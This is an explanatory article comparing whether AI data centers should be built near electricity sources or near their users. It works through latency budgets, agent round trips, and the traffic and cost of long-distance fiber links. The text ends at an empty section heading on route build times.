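# Where to build AI data centers: near power sources or near customers

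## The choice: bring power to the computers or bring data to the power

A data center is a building or campus of buildings that houses computers storing data and running software for people elsewhere. It needs a steady supply of electricity to run and cool the machines, and a data connection to its users. An AI data center uses a great deal of electricity but exchanges little data with its users. A thousand-word chatbot answer is about six kilobytes of text, less than a small photograph, while the campus that computes such answers can draw as much electricity as a city. A company planning a new campus can build near its users and bring in electricity over long power lines, or build near a source of electricity and send the results out over optical fiber.

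*Moving to the source* (Kumar, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Agora Energiewende, very roughly estimates that fiber costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much to build as a high-voltage line of the same length. Yet data centers still tend to cluster near cities. Builders care about more than the price per mile, including how soon a site can get electricity for its computers, which the industry calls speed to power.

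### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A running microwave oven draws about 1,000 watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough to run a thousand microwave ovens at once. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. An American home draws about 1,200 watts on average over a year, so one gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 homes.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy that one gigawatt delivers in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. About 95,000 American homes together use that much in a year.

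Planners measure a data center's size in megawatts or gigawatts and its consumption in terawatt-hours, and consumption cannot be calculated from size alone. In 2025 S&P Global, a market-data company, reported that the world's data centers had a combined capacity of almost 100 GW. Running at full capacity for a year, 100 GW would consume 876 TWh. Actual consumption in 2024 was about 415 TWh, a little under half. Part of the reason, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, is that operators fill a new data center with servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection at the outset than they need. The grid company still has to plan for the full amount, because it cannot know when the servers will arrive.

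### Training and inference

Training is the computing that creates or improves an AI model. It is often a single job that keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and no user is waiting for its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot or a command to a coding assistant. These requests come from people or programs, and people notice slow replies.

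Kumar concludes that distance to users is largely irrelevant for training. He thinks it matters little for most inference too, because computing the answer takes much longer than sending data over the network. The argument is weaker for short replies, where the network trip is a larger share of the wait.

The heavier uses also consume much of the electricity. The IEA calculated that if a simple AI text query replaced every conventional internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume today. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. When a job takes ten minutes to run, a few extra hundredths of a second to deliver the result make almost no difference.

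### Lines, fiber and grid connections

A transmission line carries bulk power over long distances at high voltage, usually on tall steel towers. The high voltage reduces the power lost as heat in the wires. That loss grows with the square of the current, and doubling the voltage delivers the same power with half the current, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Near the customer, a substation (a fenced yard of transformers and switches) lowers the voltage again.

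A fiber route is the path of a cable that carries data as pulses of light through glass strands. Long routes run underground, along poles or across the seabed. A remote site may need a new cable to the nearest existing route, and sometimes a new internet exchange point, a facility where separate networks exchange traffic. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide study of where to put data centers, estimates the cost of both, along with land, water and power.

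A grid connection consists of the substation and short lines that tie a site to the grid, and a contract that gives the site the right to draw a stated number of megawatts. Before agreeing to the contract, the grid company studies whether the lines and substations further back can carry the extra load. It may require network upgrades, which are reinforcements to the existing grid that the new connection makes necessary. The whole process of studies, contracts and construction is called interconnection. A campus directly under a transmission line can still get no power from it if the grid is congested, meaning that other customers already use all the line can carry.

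### Three kinds of site

**Near users.** A data center in or close to a large market sends data only a short distance, but long transmission lines bring its power from distant plants. If the lines into the region are full, someone has to build new ones before the data center can run at full size. Qu and colleagues put the usual time for a new line at four to eight years, compared with one to two for a large data center.

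A data center campus can be built **beside generation**, next to a power plant, wind farm or solar farm that supplies it directly, with fiber covering the long distance to users. The industry calls this co-location. A co-located campus can keep a grid connection for the hours when its plant is out of service, or it can run islanded, on its own supply alone, in which case it needs its own backup.

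One option is to build at a remote point where the existing grid has spare capacity, for example near a town that has lost a large factory. The campus draws on the grid's power plants in general, so it needs fiber but no plant next door or long new power line. This can be the simplest way out of a crowded region for a company that wants an ordinary grid connection, which most data centers prefer, according to the IEA. A substation with 300 MW to spare can supply a typical new data center, but not a gigawatt campus unless the grid company reinforces it, and the first large customer uses up the spare capacity.

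Projects can combine these approaches. A developer may pick a site with some spare grid capacity and add gas turbines to supply the rest, and a company with several campuses can train its models at a remote site and use one near a city to serve users who need fast responses.

### Earlier attempts to move computing to the power

The idea of moving computing to where the power is predates the AI boom. In the 2000s, Google, Microsoft and other internet companies built data centers near the hydroelectric dams of the Columbia River, in the northwestern United States, where electricity was cheap. Researchers also worked on shifting computing jobs between data centers, some to cut carbon emissions and others to manage energy use. The chip maker AMD promoted a version of this in which data centers in West Texas would power down when the wind dropped, and others in places with more electricity would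 take over their work. Michael Webber, an energy professor at the University of Texas at Austin, described it in *Knowledge Is Power Is Knowledge*, a column for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He thought viewers would not notice whether a data stream had crossed 1,000 miles of fiber or 100. He also mentioned Microsoft's experiments with data centers in the ocean, and suggested that these could sit beside offshore wind turbines.

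Only some of this history bears on the present decision. AMD's scheme moved work from hour to hour among existing data centers. It needed spare computers at the data center receiving the work, and the machines in Texas earned nothing when the wind wasn't blowing. An AI company chooses a site for a new campus once, for the life of the buildings, and wants its chips busy all the time. The hydropower sites are a closer precedent, though they are far smaller than the campuses now under construction. Cryptocurrency mining came nearer in scale. Webber cited one mine announced in Texas that would need 750 MW, about the output of a medium-sized nuclear plant.

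### Why AI has reopened the question

One reason is size, because a very large load is hard to fit into a crowded city grid. Kumar notes that most new data centers still need only a few hundred megawatts, but some under construction will draw up to a gigawatt, and developers plan larger ones, such as the Stargate project in Texas. According to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction will use 20 times as much. Each rack of servers also draws far more power than before. The IEA says that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much at its peak as 65 households.

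Total demand is also growing quickly. The IEA found that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and that consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50 percent. Data centers used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity that year, based on the global total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). In April 2026 the agency expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it had raised its projection to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is a little more than Japan uses in a year. The November figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' declared policies.

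To rise from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years, consumption must grow nearly 16 percent a year. That is slightly slower than in 2025, so the projection does not depend on a further acceleration. It does depend on finding power for an extra 515 TWh a year, equal to about 59 GW of new load running continuously.

Much of that load will arrive in very large pieces. In November, the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories", its term for data centers designed specifically for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). They average about 540 MW each, and together they would need roughly as much power as the United Kingdom does at its peak. Some of this capacity is only planned, and the IEA warned in April that some announced projects will never go ahead. But construction is under way, and the agency's satellite tracking showed the capacity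 of AI factories more than tripling in 18 months.

The other reason is that data centers are concentrated in a few places. Their 1.7 percent of world electricity use would cause little trouble if it were spread evenly, but the United States accounts for about 45 percent of it, China for 25 percent and Europe for 15 percent, and data centers are clustered within those regions too. Northern Virginia alone has roughly 13 percent of the world's operating data-center capacity, according to earlier work cited by Qu and colleagues. In Santa Clara, California, data centers account for around 60 percent of electricity demand, and Amsterdam and Dublin have responded to strained grids by banning new ones, according to Kumar. The pressure may get worse. In some of the main growth markets, the data centers now planned would, if all were built, need more power than the whole market's current peak demand,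 according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news item on the IEA's November outlook.

The kind of power a company can build near depends on the region. The IEA expects that in 2030 natural gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large data centers in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China, and renewables will supply around 70 percent in the European Union (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Building near generation could therefore mean building near a gas pipeline in Texas or a wind farm in northern Europe, with quite different costs and land needs.

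A site planner can take the decision in this order:

1. Work out how much delay the workload tolerates, which sets how far from users the site can be.
2. Size and price the fiber link.
3. Price the transmission line that a site near users would need.
4. Find out what a grid connection would cost at each candidate site, and how long it would take.
5. Compare that with building beside a power plant.
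6. Put a price on each year of waiting, and choose.

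## Working out how much delay the workload can tolerate

Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, or roughly 200,000 km per second. It covers a kilometer in 0.005 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second), so each kilometer of fiber adds about 0.010 ms to the round-trip time, which is the time a signal takes to reach the data center and return. Cables bend around towns, hills and property lines, and planners allow for this by multiplying the straight-line distance by a route factor. Qu and colleagues use a factor of 1.2:

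added round-trip time in ms = distance in km × 0.010 × 1.2

A site 2,000 km from its users, about the distance from Dallas to Washington, adds 24 ms of delay. That is roughly a tenth of the time a person takes to react to a flash of light.

The same formula converts a delay limit into a maximum distance. Qu and colleagues set the limit for ordinary online services at 100 ms and subtract 5 ms for handling the request. At 0.012 ms per km, the remaining 95 ms allows about 7,900 km, a little more than the distance from New York to Moscow. An AI model needs far longer than 5 ms to start answering, so the 100 ms is best treated as a limit on network delay alone. A 50 ms limit reduces the distance to 3,750 km, still nearly the width of the United States. In their global siting model, the 50 ms limit raised the share of delayed data-center capacity that stayed without power by only about 3 percent.

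### How real routes compare

The factor of 1.2 comes from *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018), which used a map of 540 long-distance American links and found that the typical cable route was 20 percent longer than a straight line between its ends. A trip across the country uses several links, and the best available chain between large cities was typically about 1.3 times the straight-line distance. Ordinary internet traffic did much worse, at about 2.1 times, largely because internet providers prefer cheap routes to short ones.

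Even a known cable can be slower than its length suggests. The 944 km line between Salt Lake City and Phoenix should give a round trip of 9.25 ms, but the fastest that Bozkurt and colleagues recorded took 15.1 ms. They also found that some fiber owners add spools of extra fiber to a link to sell faster and slower grades of service.

Recent measurements show the same spread. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* give monthly averages for its own network, and Microsoft publishes median delays between its Azure cloud regions. The distances below are approximate.

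| Route | Straight-line distance | Formula with factor 1.2 | Measured round trip | Route factor implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London to New York (Verizon, October 2026) | 5,570 km | 67 ms | 70 ms | 1.3 |
| Virginia to California (Microsoft, June 2025) | 3,900 km | 47 ms | 70–74 ms | 1.8 |
| Virginia to Texas (Microsoft, June 2025) | 2,200 km | 26 ms | 37–38 ms | 1.7 |

The formula works well across the Atlantic, where cables run nearly straight, but it underestimates delay over land. With a factor of 2.1, a site 2,000 km away adds 42 ms instead of 24, and the 100 ms limit allows a distance of about 4,500 km instead of 7,900. A company that leases fiber along a direct route can expect a delay close to the formula's estimate, while one that relies on the public internet should plan for the higher delay.

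### The parts of the wait

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. It has three main parts:

- the **network** time for the request to arrive and the first token to come back
- the **queue**, while the request waits for a free place on the chips
- **prompt processing**, while the model reads the whole request, including any earlier conversation or documents sent with it

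*A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026), a paper by the network equipment maker Cisco, gives an example in which the queue takes 120 ms, prompt processing 190 ms and the network 40 ms, for a total delay of 350 ms. Moving the data center 2,000 km farther from the user would raise the total to 374 ms, an increase of about 7 percent.

The other two parts, queueing and reading the prompt, vary far more than that. Cisco puts the queue at 5 to 20 ms on a lightly loaded service and at 50 to more than 300 ms on a busy one. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes 50 to 150 ms, and an 8,000-token prompt takes 200 to 800 ms. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Dinesh and Thorstenson, 2026) measured a fixed wait of about 151 ms plus 0.094 ms per prompt token for Mistral 7B, a small open model. At that rate, the model reads about 250 extra tokens, less than a page of text, in 24 ms.

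Distance has little effect after the first token. The data center sends tokens as the model produces them, and each is delayed by the same few hundredths of a second, so the text appears at the same speed as it would from a nearby data center. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to patients' preferences, three commercial models took an average of 8.8, 9.0 and 18.2 seconds to return an answer.

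 An extra 24 ms is about 0.3 percent of the shortest of these.

All this assumes that the whole model sits at one site. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that split a model's layers among distant servers to make use of cheap hardware. In these systems, the user's computer exchanges data with every server for every token. If the exchange with just one server added 24 ms of network delay per token, a 500-token answer would spend 12 seconds in transit. A remote site therefore has to hold a complete copy of each model it runs.

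### Queues against distance: two tests

In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) compared the delays caused by distance and by queues on a commercial service. They sent requests to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs data centers in regions around the world. Each prompt was under ten tokens, so processing it took almost no time and the wait was mostly network and queueing delay. They sent 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025, from seven regions to six, and repeated the test in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 samples in total.

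The median wait generally grew with distance and was shortest for requests that stayed within their own region. But in London, Virginia and Oregon, even local requests sometimes waited a long time. Martin and Dogar compared regions by the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5 percent of requests exceed. For requests from any of those three places, it was lowest when the request went to another continent.

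The researchers attribute the delays to queues. London's median wait rose during the local working day, as it would if customers were competing for chips, although Oregon's showed no such pattern. In the second round, they also timed how long it took to open a connection, which involves the network but no AI computing. Those times stayed steady while the waits for a token varied. The evidence is indirect, because AWS does not publish data on its queues. A typical request was still fastest when served nearby, so the result supports having spare chips, wherever they are, rather than choosing distant sites for their own sake.

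GORGO is a system for choosing which site should answer each request. Toniolo and colleagues illustrate the choice with a request that arrives on the US West Coast when the local servers are busy. Staying local takes 3 ms of network time and about 300 ms of waiting. An idle server in Germany answers sooner because it takes 281 ms of network time and no waiting. A server in Israel takes only 183 ms of network time, but its queue adds 196 ms, making it the slowest of the three.

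A router can also reduce prompt processing by sending a request to a server that still has the results for the same opening text in memory, such as earlier turns of the conversation. For each site, GORGO adds up the network time, the queueing time and the time to process the rest of the prompt, then picks the site with the lowest total. In the February version of the paper, with servers on the US West Coast, in Germany and in Israel, a single central router using this rule cut the median time to first token by a factor of 2.5 compared with routing to the least busy server. Each run lasted only a minute, with ten requests in progress at a time.

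A July revision replayed recorded user traffic on servers in Ashburn (Virginia), Frankfurt and Seoul. In one test the researchers let the system tune itself to shorten the first-token wait, and it ended up ignoring queues and sending nearly every request to the nearest server:

| Routing rule | Median time to first token | 95th percentile, first token | 95th percentile, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
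| Nearly everything to the nearest server | 180 ms | 1,072 ms | 12.5 s |
| Fewest requests in progress | 274 ms | 1,285 ms | 2.6 s |
| Random choice | 283 ms | 1,456 ms | 2.9 s |
| Most reusable text in memory | 288 ms | 1,468 ms | 3.6 s |

Scattering requests at random over three continents added about 100 ms at the median. Sending them all to the nearest server avoided that delay but overloaded the server, so the slowest answers took more than four times as long to finish. In a separate test with servers in the western United States, Canada and Portugal, the median wait for the first token was 244 ms with random routing and 215 ms with GORGO.

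On another day's traffic, keeping each user on the same server gave a shorter median first-token wait than GORGO did (512 ms against 586 ms), though the slow answers under that method took twice as long to complete. Distance added much less delay than a full server did, so a campus far from its users that has power for more chips can give them faster answers than a nearby one that is short of chips.

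### Sorting workloads by tolerance

How much 24 ms matters depends on what is waiting for the answer.

| Workload | Who or what is waiting | Effect of 24 ms | Distance it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs, such as summarizing a million documents overnight | Nobody until the job ends | None | Any |
| Training | Nobody until the run ends | None | Any |
| Long reasoning | A person, for tens of seconds or minutes | Too small to notice | Any |
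| Chat | A person watching for the first words | About 7 percent on a 350 ms wait | About 4,500 to 7,900 km, depending on the route |
| Coding agents | A person, while the agent makes many model calls in turn | Multiplied by the number of calls if the tools run on the user's computer | Any, if the tools run beside the model; otherwise a few thousand km |
| Live voice | A person in a conversation | Small, but it adds to every pause | A few thousand km on a direct, steady route |
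| Robot control | A moving machine | Often longer than the whole time available | Same site or same city |

A company that spreads one training run over several sites needs very large data links between them. A planner can choose the time of day for batch jobs as well as the place.

**Live voice** tolerates the least delay of the services people use directly. The ITU's *One-way transmission time* (2003), a recommendation from the UN telecommunications agency, advises network planners to keep delay under 400 ms in each direction and warns that much shorter delays can spoil many calls. ITWissen.info's *G114* gives a common reading of the same standard, in which any delay under 150 ms is acceptable. A site 2,000 km away uses 12 ms of that 150 ms in each direction. These limits are for calls between two people. When one speaker is an AI model, queueing and computing lengthen the silence after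 each sentence, which leaves less time for data to travel.

OpenAI says its voice service needs short, steady round trips so that taking turns in conversation feels natural. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Outlines WebRTC Architecture for Low-Latency Voice AI at Scale* (2026), the company uses small relays close to users to pass audio to separate servers that keep track of each conversation. The relays only forward data, so they need little electricity and can sit in a city without straining the grid.

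Some of the delay in a voice call comes from poor phone reception, which moving the data center closer would not fix. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026), a study of mobile networks, emulated a voice assistant under several kinds of reception. It found that delays grew as conditions worsened and that the end of the reply came much later on a congested network.

**Robot control** is the clearest case for building near customers. A machine that corrects its movements 100 times a second has 10 ms for each correction. If computing takes 5 ms of that, the formula allows a distance of at most 417 km, with no margin for a delayed signal. Machines that make corrections more often need the computer on the premises.

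Qu and colleagues assume that 5 percent of computing, including robot control and safety systems, must stay local. They also assume that 25 percent of the work on AI-type servers and 10 percent on other servers can move anywhere in the world or to another hour. The rest can move within the 100 ms limit. The results do not depend heavily on these shares. Changing the share of delay-tolerant work by 10 percent changed the amount of delayed capacity by less than 1.8 percent.

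### An agent that makes 50 calls

An agent works in a loop. The model generates a step, a tool carries it out (opening a file, running a test, searching a database), and the result goes back to the model for the next step. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes dozens of requests to the model to fix one bug while its tools run on the user's computer. The requests must run in order because each depends on the result of the one before, so their delays add up.

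Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to a model 2,000 km away. If its tools run on the user's computer, each call requires a 24 ms round trip, so the network adds 50 × 24 ms, or 1.2 seconds. If the tools run on a server beside the model, only the user's instruction and the final answer travel the 2,000 km, and the network adds 24 ms in total.

Whether 1.2 seconds matters depends on the model's speed. Suppose each of the 50 calls needs 200 ms before the first token and then produces 300 tokens. Cisco lists Claude Opus 4.6, a large and capable model, at 23 to 25 ms per token, and the fastest service for a strong open model at about 0.47 ms per token. Excluding tool time, the 50 calls would take about 370 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 seconds with the open model.

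| Where the tools run | Network time | Share of the wait at 24 ms per token | Share of the wait at 0.47 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | 0.024 s | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| On the user's computer, direct fiber | 1.2 s | 0.3% | 7% |
| On the user's computer, ordinary internet route | 2.1 s | 0.6% | 11% |

Opening a new secure connection typically takes two extra round trips before the request can go, so an agent that reconnects for every call makes 150 round trips instead of 50. On direct fiber that comes to 3.6 seconds, or 17 percent of the wait with the fast model. Keeping one connection open avoids these extra trips. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* does this and sends only what is new at each step. OpenAI reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40 percent faster. Figures in InfoQ show gains of about 15 percent on simple coding tasks and 39 percent on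 complex ones. Much of the gain comes from not resending and reprocessing the whole conversation at each step, which would save time at any distance.

An agent's tools may also be in a different place from both the user and the model. For example, an agent that searches a company's records may run beside the model and still make 50 requests to a database in another city. The distance between the model and the system it calls most often therefore matters most.

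### The case for computing close to users

Faster chips shorten computing time but not network delay, which agents multiply by making repeated round trips. Cisco argues from these two trends that inference will have to move closer to users. InfoQ (2026) reported that as models sped up, these round trips became a dominant source of delay in agents' work.

In Cisco's example, an agent calls a model 100 times with a network delay of 50 ms in each direction, which adds 10 seconds in total. On most current hardware, that is 10 percent or less of inference time. On the fastest hardware, which Cisco thinks may show where the industry will be in two or three years, it is 25 to 45 percent of inference time, or 20 to 31 percent of the total wait.

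Cisco's calculation is sound, but it assumes a very long distance. A 100 ms round trip corresponds to about 8,300 km of direct route, or 4,800 km on an ordinary internet path. For a site 2,000 km away on direct fiber, the network would add 2.4 seconds instead of 10, and the 25 to 45 percent would fall to between 6 and 11 percent. Cisco's example also places the agent far from the model. Putting them side by side removes almost all of the delay and costs much less than building a data center in every city.

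Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells equipment to the phone and internet companies that would run these local sites, and its paper presents the change to them as an opportunity. Companies that rent out computing capacity near users also stand to gain.

There are further reasons to stay close to customers, some of which have little to do with speed. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for running models at or near where data originates, lists privacy for medical and personal records and the ability to keep working with a poor connection or none. It also cites autonomous driving, which needs decisions within milliseconds. These are good reasons to put a small model in a car, a hospital or a phone, but they apply to only a small part of the computing that a large campus does.

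Few independent measurements from 2026 are available so far, and they only partly support the argument. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) compared small local devices, nearby machines and a server with AI chips. The server computed answers fastest, but the best option overall depended on whether the comparison also included the time for tokens to reach the user. The researchers added the network delay artificially and plan to repeat the work on real networks. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) timed a commercial model from the French company Mistral, estimated the network delay by signaling the server every second, and subtracted it. After outliers were also removed, the lengths of the prompt and the answer accounted for nearly all the variation in the remaining time. This suggests that users of that service could have gotten quicker replies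 by sending shorter prompts.

AI companies' current choices support the same conclusion. When Martin and Dogar mapped the AWS service, it offered the small Claude Haiku model in many regions and the much larger Claude Opus 4.1 in only three. Large models need scarce, power-hungry chips, and a local site with a few racks cannot hold many of these chips. If the fastest hardware becomes standard and agents' tools stay on users' computers, a company may want some of its capacity within about 1,000 km of its main markets. That would be a reason to build a modest site near each market for agents and voice, while training, batch work and long reasoning could still go wherever power is available.

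### Limits other than user delay

#### Copying data between buildings

A cloud region usually consists of several data centers in the same area, far enough apart that one fire or power failure will not stop them all. Many databases in a region copy data synchronously, storing each change in a second building before confirming it to the customer, so that losing one building loses no data. Every change then waits for a round trip between the buildings.

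At 50 km the round trip is about 0.6 ms, so a program that makes 1,000 changes one after another waits 0.6 seconds in total. At 2,000 km it would wait 24 seconds. Even between Microsoft's two neighboring regions in the eastern United States, which are 10 ms apart, it would wait 10 seconds. Oracle advises customers who connect its cloud to Microsoft's to put their database in the Oracle site closest to their Microsoft site.

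The distance limit on synchronous copying keeps a cloud company building near its existing data centers, even where the local grid is full. A copy sent after the database has confirmed the change can travel any distance, but a failure may then lose the most recent changes. Synchronous copying matters much less for AI. A training run saves its progress from time to time and can store the copies on the same campus, and a server answering questions changes little data that needs to be kept. The distance limit applies mainly when a customer wants the AI model and its business database in the same region.

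#### Data-residency law

Some laws and contracts require certain data, such as health or government records, to stay within a country or group of countries. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets companies send personal data outside the bloc only under certain conditions. In Cisco's account of how a request travels, the gateway that receives it applies such rules before a data center is chosen. A site that would break a rule is ruled out, however quickly it could respond.

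Qu and colleagues do not model data security, and they note that moving computing across the world on the scale they propose depends on governments removing barriers to data flows. Companies can still move computing long distances within one jurisdiction. Microsoft measures a round trip of about 36 ms between central Sweden and western Germany, close to the figure between Virginia and Texas. The round trip between Virginia and western Germany takes about 94 ms, which is within the 100 ms limit, but a company with regulated customers in both the European Union and the United States may need a site on each side of the Atlantic.

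## Sizing and pricing the fiber link

Electricity limits how many tokens a campus can produce, and so how much data it can send. For a campus running at full power:

traffic in bits per second = power in watts ÷ joules per token × bytes per token × 8

A watt is one joule (J) per second, so a one-gigawatt campus uses a billion joules every second. The planner has to assume the other two values, and both are uncertain.

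### Text from a one-gigawatt campus

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the electricity that 46 AI models used on recent NVIDIA chips. Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, used 0.15 J per token in ordinary conversation and 0.31 J on problems that need long reasoning. They measured only the AI chips, which account for 50 to 70 percent of a data center's power, so the whole site uses 1.4 to 2 times as much. Other estimates are higher. *Position* (2026), a paper on energy as a measure of AI output, gives about 3.5 J for a model with around 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 1.1 to 1.2 J after optimization. The range in *Photons = Tokens* (2026) converts to 0.36 to 7.2 J.

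A planner can assume 1 J per token for the whole site and also test 0.1 J and 10 J. At 1 J, the one-gigawatt campus produces a billion tokens a second. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure in the keynote printed in the company's *Transcript* (2026). He said that output from a one-gigawatt site would rise from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second over two years. The higher rate works out to 1.4 J per token.

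The range is tenfold because the same chips can run at very different efficiencies. In one test described in *InferenceX Articles*, a series from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, however, reports up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its newest system than from the one before, so a campus that replaces its chips could send much more data without using more power.

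A token of plain text takes about 5 bytes, but a chatbot's answer arrives in many small messages, each wrapped in labels that identify its contents for the user's software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use this method, called server-sent events (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, found that streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per token. At that rate, a thousand-word answer grows from six kilobytes to about half a megabyte.

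A billion tokens a second at 400 bytes each is 3.2 trillion bits a second, or 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps). The table shows the result with each assumption ten times higher and ten times lower.

| Energy per token | 40 bytes per token | 400 bytes per token | 4,000 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 J | 3.2 Tbps | 32 Tbps | 320 Tbps |
| 1 J | 0.32 Tbps | 3.2 Tbps | 32 Tbps |
| 10 J | 0.03 Tbps | 0.32 Tbps | 3.2 Tbps |

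Long-distance fiber works in pairs, with one strand for each direction. Each strand carries many colors of light, and each color is a separate channel. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts 64 channels of 0.8 Tbps each, or 51.2 Tbps per pair. The middle estimate of 3.2 Tbps would use about 6 percent of that. Signals weaken and blur over long distances, which can force the channels to run slower, but even at half capacity the campus would use only an eighth of the pair. Only one of the nine combinations in the table needs more than one pair, and seven pairs would carry it.

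Coding agents send far more data to the campus than chatbots do, because many of them resend the whole conversation with every request. In SemiAnalysis's test, which replays recorded coding sessions, the median request contained 140,000 tokens, or about 700 kilobytes of text. A campus that only answered such requests, with 300 tokens in each answer, would receive about 19 Tbps, six times what it would send, and one fiber pair could still carry the traffic. Agents that send only what is new at each step would need much less capacity.

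### Images and video

Generated video produces little traffic for the power it uses. Chung and colleagues found that making one short clip took between 26,000 J and 1.16 million J of chip energy. If the rest of the site doubles those figures and each clip is a 5-megabyte (MB) file, video produces less traffic than text for the same energy. Images need 10 to 100 times less energy than clips, so a campus can make and send many more of them.

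Traffic can be much heavier when users send video to the campus. In Bouazizi's tests, a question about a recorded clip required uploading about 1.3 MB and returned a short text answer. In this table, the energy figures for uploaded clips and live cameras are illustrative, as are all file sizes except the 1.3 MB.

| Work filling the whole campus | Site energy | Data | Traffic | Fiber pairs needed |
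|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making video clips, low-energy model | 52,000 J each | 5 MB each | 0.8 Tbps out | 1 |
| Making video clips, high-energy model | 2.3 million J each | 5 MB each | 0.02 Tbps out | 1 |
| Making images | 1,000 J each | 1 MB each | 8 Tbps out | 1 |
| Answering questions about uploaded clips | 100 J each | 1.3 MB each | 104 Tbps in | 3 |
| Watching live cameras | 10 W per camera | 5 million bits per second each | 500 Tbps in | 10 |

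Software on the user's device can reduce these uploads by converting selected frames into tokens before sending them. Bouazizi reports 2.2 to 2.5 bytes per token for one such system. This reduction doesn't apply to cameras that send ordinary video.

### What a new route costs

The Fiber Broadband Association (2026), an American industry group, surveys network builders every year. In 2025 the median cost was $18 per foot for underground fiber and $8 per foot for aerial fiber, which hangs from poles.

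| Method | Per km | Per mile | 500 km route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried | $59,000 | $95,000 | $30 million |
| Aerial | $26,000 | $42,000 | $13 million |

The buried figure falls within the $40,000 to $75,000 per km quoted in *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers in the United States* (Vabson, Za’ter and colleagues, 2026). Labor makes up 72 percent of the buried figure, so the number of strands in the cable has little effect on the price. Epoch AI puts the material for an extra pair of strands at about $57 per km. The burial method has a larger effect, since laying cable straight into the ground costs about 40 percent less than putting it in new conduit (empty pipe). However, conduit lets the owner add cables later without digging again.

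Most respondents build networks for homes and businesses, and POTs and PANs' *Rising Costs of Broadband Construction* (2026) points out that national figures hide large regional differences in labor costs. Aerial fiber is the less predictable choice because the pole's owner may have to move other wires or replace the pole before a builder can hang a cable. The builder usually pays for this "make-ready" work, which ISE Magazine's *Speed Gains Surge as Rural Build Costs Climb* reports has cost as much as 150 percent of the original construction budget. In Community Networks' *National Fiber Buildout Goes Local*, an engineer at one regional provider said rural routes that once cost $20,000 to $25,000 per mile now cost as much as $100,000.

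The price per foot covers building the cable route. A working link also needs:

- **Amplifier sites.** Fiber loses about 0.2 decibels of signal per km, so after 70 km only about 4 percent of the light is left. A 622-mile route in Oregon, California and Nevada has 13 amplifier sites, about one every 45 miles, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*.
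- **Optical equipment at each end**, which turns data into light and back. At 0.8 Tbps per channel, the middle text estimate needs only four channels.
- **Rights of way**, the permissions to cross private land, roads, railways and rivers.
- **A second route** on a separate path, which roughly doubles the construction cost.

Even so, the link is a small part of the budget. Epoch AI's figures imply that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $9 billion for the buildings and $15 billion for the AI servers. Two separate 500 km buried routes would add about $60 million, or 0.25 percent, to that total.

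A company can avoid most of the construction by leasing unused strands, known as dark fiber, and attaching its own equipment. Prices per kilometer are mostly private. In July 2026 Google agreed to a dark fiber deal with Verizon worth more than $1 billion, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*.

### How long a route takes to build

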